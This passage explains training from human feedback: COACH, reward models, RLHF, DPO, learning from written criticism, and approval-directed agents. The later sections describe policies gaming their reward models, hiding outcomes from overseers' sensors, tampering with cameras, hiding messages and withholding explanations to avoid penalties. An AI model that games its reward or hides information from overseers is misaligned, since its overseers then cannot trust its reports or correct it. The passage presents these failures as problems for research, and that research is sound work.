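Participants scored every step on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from scolding and a mild electric shock at the negative end to praise and treats at the positive end, and "Do Nothing" at zero. Each participant watched three walks. In the first two, the dog was bad, alright or good, depending on the participant's group. In the third, it followed the alright route for every group. The researchers compared the groups' scores for the first step of the third walk, when all three saw the same action.

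| Dog's behaviour in the first two walks | Mean score | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

Trainers gave the same step mild praise when it was an improvement and criticism when it wasn't. The group that had watched a bad dog differed significantly from each of the other two (p < 0.01), which didn't differ significantly from each other. Fatigue can't easily explain this, because tired trainers would give less feedback rather than reverse it.

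The result is good evidence that scores depend on the current policy, at least in this small task, but weaker evidence about how they depend on it. If participants were scoring the advantage, an alright step from a dog that always took that route should have earned about zero, since it was no better or worse than usual, but the mean score was −18.3. Participants may have been punishing the dog for failing to improve, which the advantage doesn't measure.

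### Scores as advantages

MacGlashan and colleagues built their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), on the idea that a score estimates the advantage. We can derive its update from the expected return J. Let d(s) be how often the policy visits state s, counting later visits less because of discounting. A standard result in reinforcement learning gives

∇J = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ Q(s, a) ∇π(a | s)

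Since ∇π = π · ∇ log π, this is an average over the policy's own states and actions:

∇J = E[ Q(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

Subtracting the state's value V(s) from Q doesn't change the average, because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1:

Σₐ V(s) ∇π(a | s) = V(s) · ∇(Σₐ π(a | s)) = V(s) · ∇1 = 0

We can therefore replace Q with the advantage, which gives the policy gradient defined earlier. COACH puts the trainer's score f in place of the advantage, so each scored action changes the parameters by

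Δθ = α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

where α is the step size.

Advantage feedback fades as the policy improves, because V rises towards the value of the best action. In the merging example, holding is worth 6 and yielding is worth 9. The table adds a lane change worth 8, which the car makes too rarely to affect its average.

| Chance of holding | Value of the state | Advantage of yielding | Advantage of changing lanes | Advantage of holding |
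|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.6 | +2.4 | +1.4 | −0.6 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | +0.3 | −0.7 | −2.7 |
| 0 | 9.0 | 0 | −1.0 | −3.0 |

Once the car yields reliably, the supervisor can stop praising it without undoing what it has learned, because a score of zero leaves the policy unchanged. Feedback on the lane change shifts from praise to criticism, much as it did for the virtual dog's alright route. This shift lets a trainer reward a partial improvement now and demand more later.

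A single score can also apply to a whole stretch of behaviour. COACH keeps a running sum of the recent gradients, called an eligibility trace:

e ← λe + ∇ log π(a | s)

The score then multiplies e instead of the latest gradient alone, and λ sets how quickly older actions lose credit. In tests on the wheeled robot, which acted every 33 milliseconds, MacGlashan and colleagues used λ = 0.95 for ordinary scores and 0.9999 for a special score of +4. At 0.9999, an action from a minute earlier still received about 83% as much credit as the latest one.

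With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. For one of them, the trainer first taught the robot to follow a ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, then gave a +4. The robot learned to drive to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at this one and at another that combined separately trained parts. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew COACH well, so ordinary users might not do as well.

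### What convergence requires

At a local optimum, no small change to the parameters would improve the policy, though a large one might. The earlier guarantee of a local optimum requires the average score for each action to equal Q or the advantage under the current policy. Adding an amount to the score that depends only on the state doesn't change the result on average. The guarantee also requires states and actions to occur as often as they would under the current policy.

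A real trainer can't see the policy's probabilities and has to estimate them by watching. To score a hold correctly, the supervisor would need to know how often the car holds, what it will do after this merge, and how those later actions will turn out. The proof shows what COACH would do with such scores, but the virtual dog experiment suggests that people give a different kind of feedback.

Shah and colleagues found that COACH can settle on the wrong policy if the trainer scores immediate reward, or only says whether each action matches what they wanted, because COACH ignores the discount factor, γ. In their example, going left earns 4 immediately and about 14 in total, while going right earns 10 immediately. Left is better only when γ is above 0.6, but COACH treats γ as 1 and so learns to go left whatever γ is. Their variant, E-COACH, weights the update at step t by γᵗ. They prove that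 it converges for both kinds of feedback and for advantages, though possibly to a local optimum or a saddle point.

Reusing old scores causes a further problem. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, adapted COACH for neural networks and trained policies in the game Minecraft with 10 to 15 minutes of human interaction. To get more from each score, they stored scored stretches of behaviour and trained on them repeatedly, multiplying each action's gradient by

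π_now(a | s) / π_then(a | s)

If the car held 80% of the time when the supervisor scored it and now holds 40% of the time, an old example of holding counts half as much. This weighting corrects for how often the current policy takes the action, but it can't correct the score. A supervisor who scored advantages would have given yielding +2.4 when the car held 80% of the time. If the car now holds only 10% of the time, the score should be +0.3, so the stored score is eight times too large.

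### Comparisons and reward models

COACH learns only while someone is watching and scoring, and a large network may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. With a reward model, people judge only a small sample of the policy's behaviour. Supervised learning trains this second network to predict their judgements, and its predictions serve as reward for the rest of the practice. TAMER's Ĥ is already a simple reward model that predicts scores. Fitting a reward model to comparisons instead means people don't have to give consistent numbers.

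The usual way to fit comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952. If a reward model gives clips A and B the rewards r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a larger gap moves it closer to 0 or 1. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding 100 to every reward would not change them. Training adjusts the rewards to minimise −log P for the choices people made.

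Suppose the model gives a reward of 0.5 to a clip of the car holding and 0.2 to a clip of it yielding. It predicts that the supervisor will prefer yielding with probability 1 / (1 + e^0.3), or 0.43. The supervisor does prefer yielding, so the loss is −log 0.43 = 0.85. A gradient step raises the reward for yielding by 1 − 0.43 = 0.57 times the step size and lowers the reward for holding by the same amount. With a step size of 0.5, yielding rises to 0.49 and holding falls to 0.21. The predicted probability is now 0.57, and the loss is also 0.57.

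Over many comparisons, the gap settles where the predictions match the observed frequencies. If supervisors prefer yielding 80% of the time, the gap becomes log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. The model infers how much better yielding is from how consistently people choose it. This only works if people are less consistent when the options are closer in value. But they may consistently prefer an option that is only slightly better, and the model will then overestimate the gap.

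The model also can't distinguish one supervisor who changes their mind from two groups who disagree. The same 80% could come from four people in five who always want the car to yield and one who always wants it to hold. Casper and colleagues report that in three language model projects, evaluators agreed with each other or with the researchers only 63% to 77% of the time. If a policy maximises the fitted reward, it always does what the majority prefers.

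*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the source of the simulated backflip, showed that this approach could train deep neural networks. While the policy trained on the reward model's scores, people compared clips one to two seconds long, and the reward model kept training on their accumulating choices. With 700 human comparisons per task, policies nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated control tasks. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In one game, the policy never learned to get past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game were confusing.

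Christiano and colleagues also tested comparisons against scores, using software to supply perfect feedback of both kinds. On the control tasks, a reward model trained on comparisons worked much better than one trained on each clip's exact total reward, even though the totals contained more information. They suggest that the scale of the rewards varied too much for the network to fit easily. On the Atari games, where they had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

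### Limiting drift from the starting model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines collecting judgements, fitting a reward model and optimising a policy against it. For a chatbot, the starting policy π₀ is a language model that has already learned from a large amount of text. Training then usually maximises

E[ r(y) ] − β · E[ log(π(y) / π₀(y)) ]

where y is a reply that the policy generates. The average in the second term is the KL divergence, which is zero if the policy hasn't changed and grows as it moves away from π₀. The coefficient β sets how much this drift costs. Casper and colleagues note that without such a penalty, language models in this kind of training often learn to produce nonsense that the reward model scores highly.

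The best policy for this objective has a simple form:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

We can use it to work out what the car will do. The car starts out holding with probability 0.8, so the odds of yielding are 0.2 / 0.8, or 1 to 4. The reward model scores yielding 1.39 higher than holding, and e^1.39 ≈ 4. With β = 1, the odds become 1 to 1 and the car yields half the time. With β = 0.5, they become 4 to 1 and it yields 80% of the time. With β = 0.1, it almost always yields.

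The starting policy therefore acts like a prior belief, and the rewards act like evidence. The prior helps when the reward model is unreliable, but it also preserves the starting policy's faults. With β = 1, the car still holds at half its merges, although the supervisors preferred yielding in 80% of comparisons.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, removes the separate reward model by turning this formula around. Solving for the reward gives

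r(y) = β · log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + constant

The constant is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it disappears when we subtract one reward from another. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that a person prefers reply y₁ to reply y₂ in terms of the policy alone:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−β[log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂))])

Training adjusts the policy to make the observed choices more probable under this formula. It needs no reinforcement learning, and the policy doesn't have to generate new replies during training.

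For the car, π = π₀ at the start, so the predicted probability that a supervisor prefers yielding is 0.5. With β = 1, the gradient of log P with respect to θ is −0.5. One step of size 1 lowers θ from 1.386 to 0.886, and the chance of holding falls from 0.80 to 0.71. If supervisors keep preferring yielding 80% of the time, training ends with the car yielding at half its merges, the same result as RLHF with β = 1.

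The two methods agree here because the policy can represent the best solution and the comparisons cover both actions. But in a language model, most possible replies appear in no comparison. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two replies in each pair, so training can make both less likely while some third reply becomes more likely. The drift penalty can also fail. If every supervisor prefers yielding every time, the loss keeps falling as the chance of yielding approaches 1, and no positive β will stop it. A designer can prevent this by stopping training early or by assuming that supervisors make errors at some rate. For their reward model, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answered at random 10% of the time.

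### Why a reward model goes out of date

A reward model learns from behaviour that an earlier policy produced. Suppose that policy slowed down by at most 20 km/h when it yielded, and supervisors preferred the clips in which it slowed down more. A reward model that fits these choices might give 0.1 points for every km/h the car slows down. The new policy then earns 10 points by braking from 100 km/h to a complete stop on the motorway, five times as much as any clip in the training data would earn. This can happen even though every comparison was accurate, because none included a car stopping.

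A policy that searches more thoroughly for high predictions benefits more from errors like this. Imagine 100 equally good ways to merge, each with a true reward of 0, and a reward model whose errors are random and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest prediction will average about 2.5, or about 3.2 with 1,000 options, and all of it will be error. This is over-optimisation, in which the predicted reward keeps rising while the behaviour stops improving or gets worse. Casper and colleagues point out that the reward model is least accurate away from its training data, which is where the policy will learn to go.

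Christiano and colleagues saw this in the video game Pong when they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. Software supplied the comparisons using the true game score, so overseer mistakes can't explain the failure.

The remedy is to keep collecting comparisons from the current policy, for much the same reason that DAgger collects labels on the states the policy reaches. Once the car starts stopping on the motorway, stops appear in the clips, the supervisor rejects them, and the reward model learns to give them a low reward. Designers can do the same with DPO by collecting new pairs of replies between rounds of training. The policy learns too little from each batch of comparisons if the rounds are too close together, but has time to exploit errors in the reward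 model if they are too far apart. Designers can watch for such exploitation by measuring how far the policy has drifted, or by training several reward models and checking where their predictions disagree.

New comparisons correct the reward model's overestimates better than its underestimates. If the reward model scores stopping too highly, the policy will stop more often and the overseer will see the problem. If it scores lane changes too low, the policy will make fewer of them until they disappear from the clips, and the overseer can't prefer one. Casper and colleagues warn that such errors become hard to correct once the policy no longer produces varied behaviour, and reinforcement learning tends to reduce that variety. Designers can keep some alternatives in the data by including clips from older policies or from random exploration. Even with varied clips, more comparisons won't correct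 a mistake that the overseer makes every time, because the reward model will learn to predict the mistake more accurately.

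## How can written criticism train a language model?

A pass or fail mark carries at most one bit of information, however long the language model's answer is. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that a sentence of criticism can locate the mistake, name the rule the answer broke or suggest a fix.

The difference between written criticism and a numerical reward matters most when a model keeps failing. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method for language models, has the model answer each question several times. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. If all eight answers to a question fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, but a critic could still write a different criticism of each answer.

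We can multiply a policy gradient by a score but not by a written criticism, so we first have to convert the criticism into a target answer, a number, or a new probability for each token (a word or part of a word). Language models can do this themselves because they already respond to instructions. If we give a model its answer along with a criticism of it, the model will often write a better answer without any change to its parameters. But the improvement lasts only while the criticism is in the model's input, so training has to make the model answer as if it had read the criticism even when it hasn't.

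### Training on a revised answer

The most direct method is Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF). *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) tested it on summaries of Reddit posts.

1. The model answers a prompt x.
2. A person criticises the answer.
3. A language model that sees the prompt, the answer and the criticism writes several revisions.
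4. A filter picks the best revision, y₁.
5. Supervised learning makes y₁ more likely in response to x alone, by minimising −log π(y₁ | x).

ILF uses the criticism only to produce a better answer to copy, and the criticism doesn't appear in the loss. ILF is therefore behaviour cloning in which a language model, rather than the overseer, supplies the replacement action.

Scheurer and colleagues collected criticism of 5,000 summaries and trained GPT-3 on the revised versions. Human judges preferred the resulting model's summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% after training on human-written summaries and 27.3% after training on the unrevised summaries. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so these gaps could easily be chance. Combining criticism with comparisons between summaries gave a larger gain. When a reward model trained on comparisons picked the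 best of 64 summaries from the model trained on revisions, judges preferred that summary to the human-written one 50.8% of the time.

The results for code are stronger. In *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) had people criticise a small model's failed Python programs. The researchers kept only the revisions that passed a set of tests, which left 78 programs to train on.

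| Training data | Test tasks solved on the first try |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| The dataset's own solutions | 22% |
| Programs repaired by people | 33% |
| Revisions based on criticism | 36% |

With only 100 test tasks, the difference between the last two rows may be due to chance. But strikingly, correct solutions from the dataset didn't help. Chen and colleagues suggest that these were harder to learn from because they were less like the model's own programs. A revision keeps most of what the model wrote and changes the part that was wrong.

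ILF trains only on the revisions that the filter accepts. Song and colleagues instead weight each revision by its reward minus the average reward of the model's first attempts. Suppose first attempts succeed 25% of the time and revisions always succeed. Each revision then gets a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If the algorithm subtracted the average reward of the revisions, as GRPO normally would, every weight would be zero, even though the model should learn every revision.

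Song and colleagues also tried training the model to predict the criticism c of its answer y to a prompt x, by adding −log π(c | x, y) to the loss. The model then learns from every failure, even if it never produces a good revision. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, with the much larger Qwen3-235B as the critic, and tested it without giving it criticism.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO, scores only | GRPO, criticism as extra input | Training on revisions | Predicting the criticism |
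|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |

In the middle column, GRPO rewarded both the first attempt and the revision, but the model could use the criticism only for the revision. On three of the four tasks, first attempts were no better than after training on scores alone. On the fourth, Binary Matrix, they were much better, so criticism used this way can sometimes improve first attempts.

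The mathematics gains are small, perhaps because the test problems came from a different source than the training problems. The critic was also far stronger than the model, so it may have passed on some of its ability. But the content of the criticism does seem to matter, because training on revisions worked less well when Song and colleagues replaced each criticism with a statement that the answer was correct or incorrect.

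### Using the model as its own teacher

A revision shows a better answer but doesn't mark which tokens in the original were wrong. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that a single reward has the same weakness because it applies equally to every token.

On-policy distillation gives feedback on each token. A student model writes an answer. At each position, a teacher model computes its own probabilities for the next token, given what the student has written so far. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Like DAgger, this trains the student on situations it reached itself.

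Ordinary distillation needs a stronger model as the teacher. In self-distillation, the same model plays both parts, and only the teacher sees the criticism. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their version SDPO. For a prompt x, an answer y and feedback f, its loss is

L(θ) = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₍before t₎) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₍before t₎) )

where the sum runs over the positions t in the answer and y₍before t₎ is the text up to that point. KL is the divergence used earlier to limit drift, the average of log(student's probability / teacher's probability) over the student's choices. The update treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed. Otherwise, training could reduce the loss by making the teacher ignore the criticism.

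Suppose a language model controls the car by writing short instructions. As the other driver runs out of road, the model writes "Drive at 100", and the supervisor replies "You should have let her in." We can compare the model's probabilities for the three tokens it wrote, with and without the supervisor's reply in its input.

| Token | Student (without criticism) | Teacher (with criticism) | log(teacher / student) |
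|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.41 |
| at | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.08 |

To keep the arithmetic short, let each position have only one alternative, with "80" as the alternative to "100". The student gives "80" a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.9, so its log ratio is +1.50. The loss at the last position is

0.8 · log(0.8 / 0.1) + 0.2 · log(0.2 / 0.9) = 1.36

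The same calculation gives 0.23 for "Drive" and 0 for "at", so the total loss is 1.59.

Hübotter and colleagues show that minimising this loss is a policy-gradient update in which each possible token's advantage is its log ratio. If each position has its own parameter, as holding and yielding did earlier, the gradient for "100" is 0.8 × 0.2 × (2.08 + 1.50) = 0.57. With a step size of 1, the probability of "100" falls from 0.80 to 0.69, "Drive" falls from 0.90 to 0.88, and "at" doesn't change. A score of −1 for the whole answer would lower the probability of "100" only to 0.77 and would also make "at" slightly less likely, although nothing was wrong with it.

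Some methods swap the two distributions in the KL divergence, which changes whether the student's or the teacher's probabilities weight each log ratio (*B-OPSD*, 2026). Weighting by the student's probabilities mainly penalises tokens that the student writes and the teacher wouldn't, while weighting by the teacher's mainly penalises the student for leaving out tokens that the teacher gives high probability.

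The teacher can see a complete correct solution instead of criticism, as in the standard method that *Adaptive Teacher Exposure for Self-Distillation in LLM Reasoning* (2026) builds on. This method requires someone to have solved the problem, while criticism only requires someone to spot what went wrong.

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on recent programming problems. The feedback was an error message or a failed test, plus one of the model's own correct solutions if it had found one. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of the problems before training, 41.2% after GRPO, 42.7% after training on the teacher's successful revisions, much as ILF does, and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO still beat GRPO when the researchers averaged its advantages into one number per answer, so its gains came from the extra information as well as from locating mistakes. But software produced the feedback, and the researchers leave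 open whether the method works for open-ended writing.

The teacher can help the model improve even on problems the teacher can't solve, seemingly by detecting some of what is wrong with each attempt. On a set of very hard programming questions, the initial teacher almost never reached a correct answer after a single round of feedback. With repeated SDPO updates, the model found a solution in 53.2% of cases within 2,750 attempts, compared with 41.5% for sampling repeatedly from the untrained model.

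The teacher changes during training because it shares its parameters with the student. When Hübotter and colleagues let it change freely, training eventually broke down and accuracy peaked at 36.1%. Accuracy reached 48.8% when they kept the original teacher and about 50% when they let it change only slowly.

A teacher's preferred token may also be wrong for the student. The teacher might begin a calculation that it can finish only because it sees the criticism. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) therefore proposes weighting each of the teacher's tokens by its effect on expected reward if the student writes everything that follows. Tokens that would lower the student's expected reward get a negative weight.

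### Training a better grader

A designer can also turn criticism into preference data by labelling the revision as preferred and the original as rejected, then training on the pair with DPO. This assumes that the revision is better. In the summary experiment, judges preferred the filtered revisions to the originals 69.1% of the time, so labelling every pair this way would get many wrong.

Another option is to use criticism to train a reward model. Ye and Benton (2026) tested this in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, using a strong language model in place of a human expert. In one task, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for AI alignment research, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each answer and then scored it out of 100. The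 reward model was based on the same weaker model as the policy.

Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 answers. This raised the average expert score by 39 points for stories and 18 for experiment plans. They then measured what share of this gain was recovered by methods that needed less expert feedback. Recovering 35% means a gain of about 14 points for stories and 6 for plans.

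The methods that used fewer resources alternated between training the policy on the grader's scores and updating the grader with new criticism of the policy's latest answers. One way to update the grader was to give it a rubric, marking instructions that the expert model wrote after studying ten graded answers. The other was to fine-tune the grader to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores.

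| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B): gain recovered | Stories: expert samples | Plans (Haiku 4.5): gain recovered | Plans: expert samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader without expert guidance | 8% | only to decide when to stop | 39% | only to decide when to stop |
| Rubrics | up to 35% | about 50 times fewer | about 35% | about 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned grader, less data | about 80% | up to 20 times fewer | 100% | 10 times fewer |
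| Fine-tuned grader, more data | 100% | 3 times fewer | 100% | more than the row above |

Here "fewer" is relative to training directly on the expert's scores. Rubrics clearly helped with stories, but almost all of the improvement came from the first one. For plans, the grader did no better with rubrics than unaided. Showing the grader a few examples of expert marking mostly failed, although separate examples for each story prompt also recovered about 35%. Rewriting the policy's instructions in response to criticism, without changing its parameters, recovered nothing for stories and 25% for plans.

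Fine-tuning needed thousands of critiques, because training on a small number made the story grader agree less with the expert. Once trained, though, the grader was much less prone to over-optimisation than one that learned only to predict the expert's scores. The score-only grader learned from as many answers as the largest fine-tuning run, but it led to over-optimisation within 200 training steps after every update. This suggests that the critiques made the grader more robust, but the two graders also differed in how they scored. The score-only grader produced a number directly, while the other wrote out its reasoning first, which may have helped regardless of what it had learned from the critiques.

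Another test gives better evidence that written criticism can be enough to train a grader. Ye and Benton showed the grader the expert's critique without the score and had it mark the answer. They then trained it to produce the same marking without seeing the critique. This recovered about 80% of the gain for stories, as much as when the grader also saw the score. An overseer may therefore be able to train a grader by explaining what is wrong, without having to score answers consistently.

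The study also supports collecting feedback throughout training. When Ye and Benton restarted the story policy from scratch, graders from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gain. The first-round grader, which had learned only from the untrained policy's answers, did not.

These results come from one or two runs of each method on two tasks. The same expert model provided the training feedback and the final scores, so if it judged stories poorly, a policy that learned to match its judgments would still score well. The study shows how efficiently a policy can learn to satisfy a particular judge, but not whether human readers would like the stories or whether the experiments would work.

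### AI systems as critics

Ye and Benton used an AI critic as a substitute for a person, but an AI critic can also be the intended overseer. Constitutional AI, a 2022 method from Anthropic, generates training data by applying a written list of principles. Scheurer and colleagues describe it as ILF with criticism from a language model. *MulFeRL* (2026) uses GPT-4o as its critic. In *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models* (2024), a smaller model learns to identify which of a policy's actions are worth imitating, so the policy can improve without calling a large model each time.

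AI criticism costs less than human criticism. Chen and colleagues paid people $23 for each criticism and repaired program, which took 27 minutes on average. But when InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, wrote both the criticism and the revisions, the trained model solved 19% to 25% of the tasks, compared with 36% using human criticism. InstructGPT's criticism was wrong or irrelevant more often than people's and covered fewer bugs, and adding more of it helped only modestly. InstructGPT's revisions may account for some of the difference, and today's models are far more capable, so these figures are a poor guide to current AI critics.

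A model can also learn to criticise its own answers by learning to predict the critic's comments. Song and colleagues trained a model this way, and it could then revise its answers using its own criticism. Its results improved, but the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

### What can go wrong

The model may misread the criticism. Researchers have measured this most directly in older models. Scheurer and colleagues asked GPT-3 models of different sizes to remove particular offensive words from a sentence. The largest got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time, while none of the smaller ones exceeded 8.2%. In the summary task, the chosen revision dealt with the main criticism in 57.4% of cases. Revisions written without the criticism fixed the same problem 30.8% of the time, so the criticism helped, but the model still often failed to address it. For code, Chen and colleagues found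 that revisions were less likely to be correct when the feedback covered more bugs.

Newer models still must be capable enough to use feedback. SDPO's advantage over GRPO was greater with larger models, and SDPO did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. A misreading of the feedback is also harder to spot in self-distillation, because there is no revised answer to inspect. The student learns to match the teacher even when the teacher misunderstood the criticism.

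A model may follow the wording of a criticism without fixing the problem. The car could respond to "let the other driver in" by slowing down briefly and then speeding up to close the gap. Tests can catch some of these revisions in programs. For summaries, ILF relies on a language model to judge whether a revision incorporates the feedback. Human judges preferred the model's choice to a random revision 56% of the time, but they preferred the longest revision to a random one 65% of the time. This suggests the filter is weak, but none of these experiments directly measured how often it accepts a superficial fix.

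The hardest part is getting a criticism to improve behaviour in new cases. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) trained models to write answers that fit a given piece of feedback, then asked for answers that fit favourable feedback. This worked well with short labels such as "Lowest Toxicity". With free-form comments on summaries, the trained model did no better than the original model. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries 51% of the time, possibly because the same label recurs across thousands of answers, while a detailed comment may fit only one.

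Better results on unseen questions, such as those Song and colleagues report, show that training on many criticisms can generalise, but not what the model learned from any one of them. A car trained on the criticism "You should have let her in, she was running out of road" should yield more often when the slip road is about to end, but not necessarily when there is plenty of road left. To test this, researchers would have to train on the criticism and then vary only the amount of road left. The studies here report average performance, which could improve even if the car had learned to yield every time.

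## Should the overseer judge the action or its results?

When an overseer tells a self-driving car that it should have let another driver merge, the overseer may be judging the car's decision not to yield or how the merge turned out. What the policy learns depends on which of the two the overseer is judging.

An overseer who judges results waits until a car has finished merging, then scores how it went. The score reflects what happened, so it can reward a manoeuvre that nobody expected to work. But training then favours anything that makes the result look good. If the overseer checks for near misses on a dashboard display, a car that keeps the other vehicle out of its sensors' view will score as well as one that merges safely.

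A supervisor who judges the action scores the car's plan to hold before anyone knows what the other driver will do. The car can't change that score by altering the display afterwards, so training gives it no reason to interfere. However, the supervisor won't approve a good plan unless they can see why it would work.

### Christiano's case for judging actions

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the case for judging actions in a 2014 essay that is also on the reference site Arbital as *Approval directed agents*. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length:

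chosen action = the a that maximises E[ rating(a) ]

Christiano compares rating actions with giving an agent a goal. A capable agent with the wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake from anyone who might correct it. A goal also has to cover every outcome the agent might cause, which in the extreme means evaluating the entire future of the universe. An overseer who rates actions only has to compare the options available now, and can decide how to handle unforeseen situations as they come up.

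If the agent can predict what rating the overseer would give, the overseer rarely has to give one, so most ratings can be hypothetical. Each predicted rating can therefore be the one the overseer would give after hours of thought, with assistants and powerful computers, even if the agent acts in a fraction of a second. One person can also oversee many agents.

An approval-directed agent takes an action only if it looks good to both the agent and the overseer, so the weaker of the two limits its decisions. For example, an approval-directed chess program plays the moves its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the best moves. Christiano suggests the overseer could instead rate smaller decisions, such as which lines of play the program should explore. Billions of these decisions, if sensible, could add up to much better chess than the overseer can play. The overseer can also improve over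 time, because an agent can advise its overseer or become the overseer of a more capable successor.

Christiano also expects mistakes to do less damage. An apathetic overseer who rates actions superficially would get an agent that works half-heartedly, and people would soon notice. This is probably the weakest step in his argument. If the overseer overrates some actions because they don't understand them, an agent that looks for the highest rating may find those actions. Christiano would address this by making the agent's internal reasoning approval-directed too, so that it wouldn't search for flaws in the ratings unless the overseer approved of the search. He considers it an open question whether anyone can build an intelligent agent this way without introducing goals internally.

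The rating scale matters even if the overseer judges well. Suppose the car estimates that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, the expected rating is 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for a detour, so the car crosses. If the overseer instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.9 for the detour and −1,000 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, the expected rating for crossing is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01, so the car takes the detour. Christiano recommends ratings that reflect how much is at stake, and low ratings for taking risks without knowing the outcome. Such ratings also imply a decision theory, discussed later.

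### Knowing what the policy knows

An overseer can be more intelligent than a policy and still be unable to judge its actions, because the policy may have used information the overseer doesn't have. Christiano called this the informed oversight problem. If U(y) is the true value of an action y, and B(y) is the overseer's rating, then maximising B amounts to maximising U only if B estimates U as well as the policy could.

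Arbital's *Informed oversight* illustrates the problem with a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions. The policy solves the puzzle but outputs only part of its answer. The overseer can find other solutions, but most don't match that part, so the overseer can't tell whether it belongs to a valid solution. In another example, the overseer wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. An overseer who can't detect the messages has to give every picture the same score, so training can't discourage hidden messages.

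Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a similar gap in systems that judge plans by predicted results. A model predicts what cameras will show, and a planner looks for actions that lead to good footage. Some of those actions work by tampering with the cameras. The model may have the information needed to distinguish tampering from a good outcome, but the predicted footage looks equally good in both cases.

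One response is to make the policy explain itself. For the Sudoku, it can show the whole solution. But a comment on the Arbital page points out that while the policy could prove a picture contains a message by revealing it, there is no equally short proof that a picture contains none. Most real decisions have arguments on both sides, and the overseer needs the policy to volunteer the ones against its own action.

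Rewarding informative explanations doesn't necessarily keep the overseer informed. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, considers a policy trained to maximise the overseer's rating plus a bonus for explaining its action. If an explanation would lower the rating by more than the bonus, the policy scores higher by withholding it. Suppose the overseer would rate an original essay 0.6 and a copied essay 0.9, but would rate the copy only 0.1 if they knew its source. With a bonus of 0.2 for a full explanation, the original essay scores 0.8 and an honestly explained copy scores 0.3. An unexplained copy scores 0.9, so training favours copying without an explanation.

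The overseer could also inspect the reasoning that led to the action. This addresses the problem directly, but it requires a way to interpret the policy's internal workings, and the method might have to differ for each type of policy.

In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders instead accepts that the overseer will usually miss the problem, and makes the penalty larger to compensate. Suppose the library is too big to search, so the overseer compares each essay with a few random books and catches copying once in 1,000 times. If undetected copying earns 1 and detected copying earns −1,000, its expected reward is

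0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 1,000 = −0.001

An original essay worth anything above zero is then the better choice. But this only works if the policy takes the rare penalty into account. A policy that learns by trial and error would have to copy about 1,000 essays, on average, before its first penalty. Saunders also notes that a policy unsure whether its essay resembles another book might write about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare, because fewer people have written about it. The policy would also have an incentive to make any copying harder to detect.

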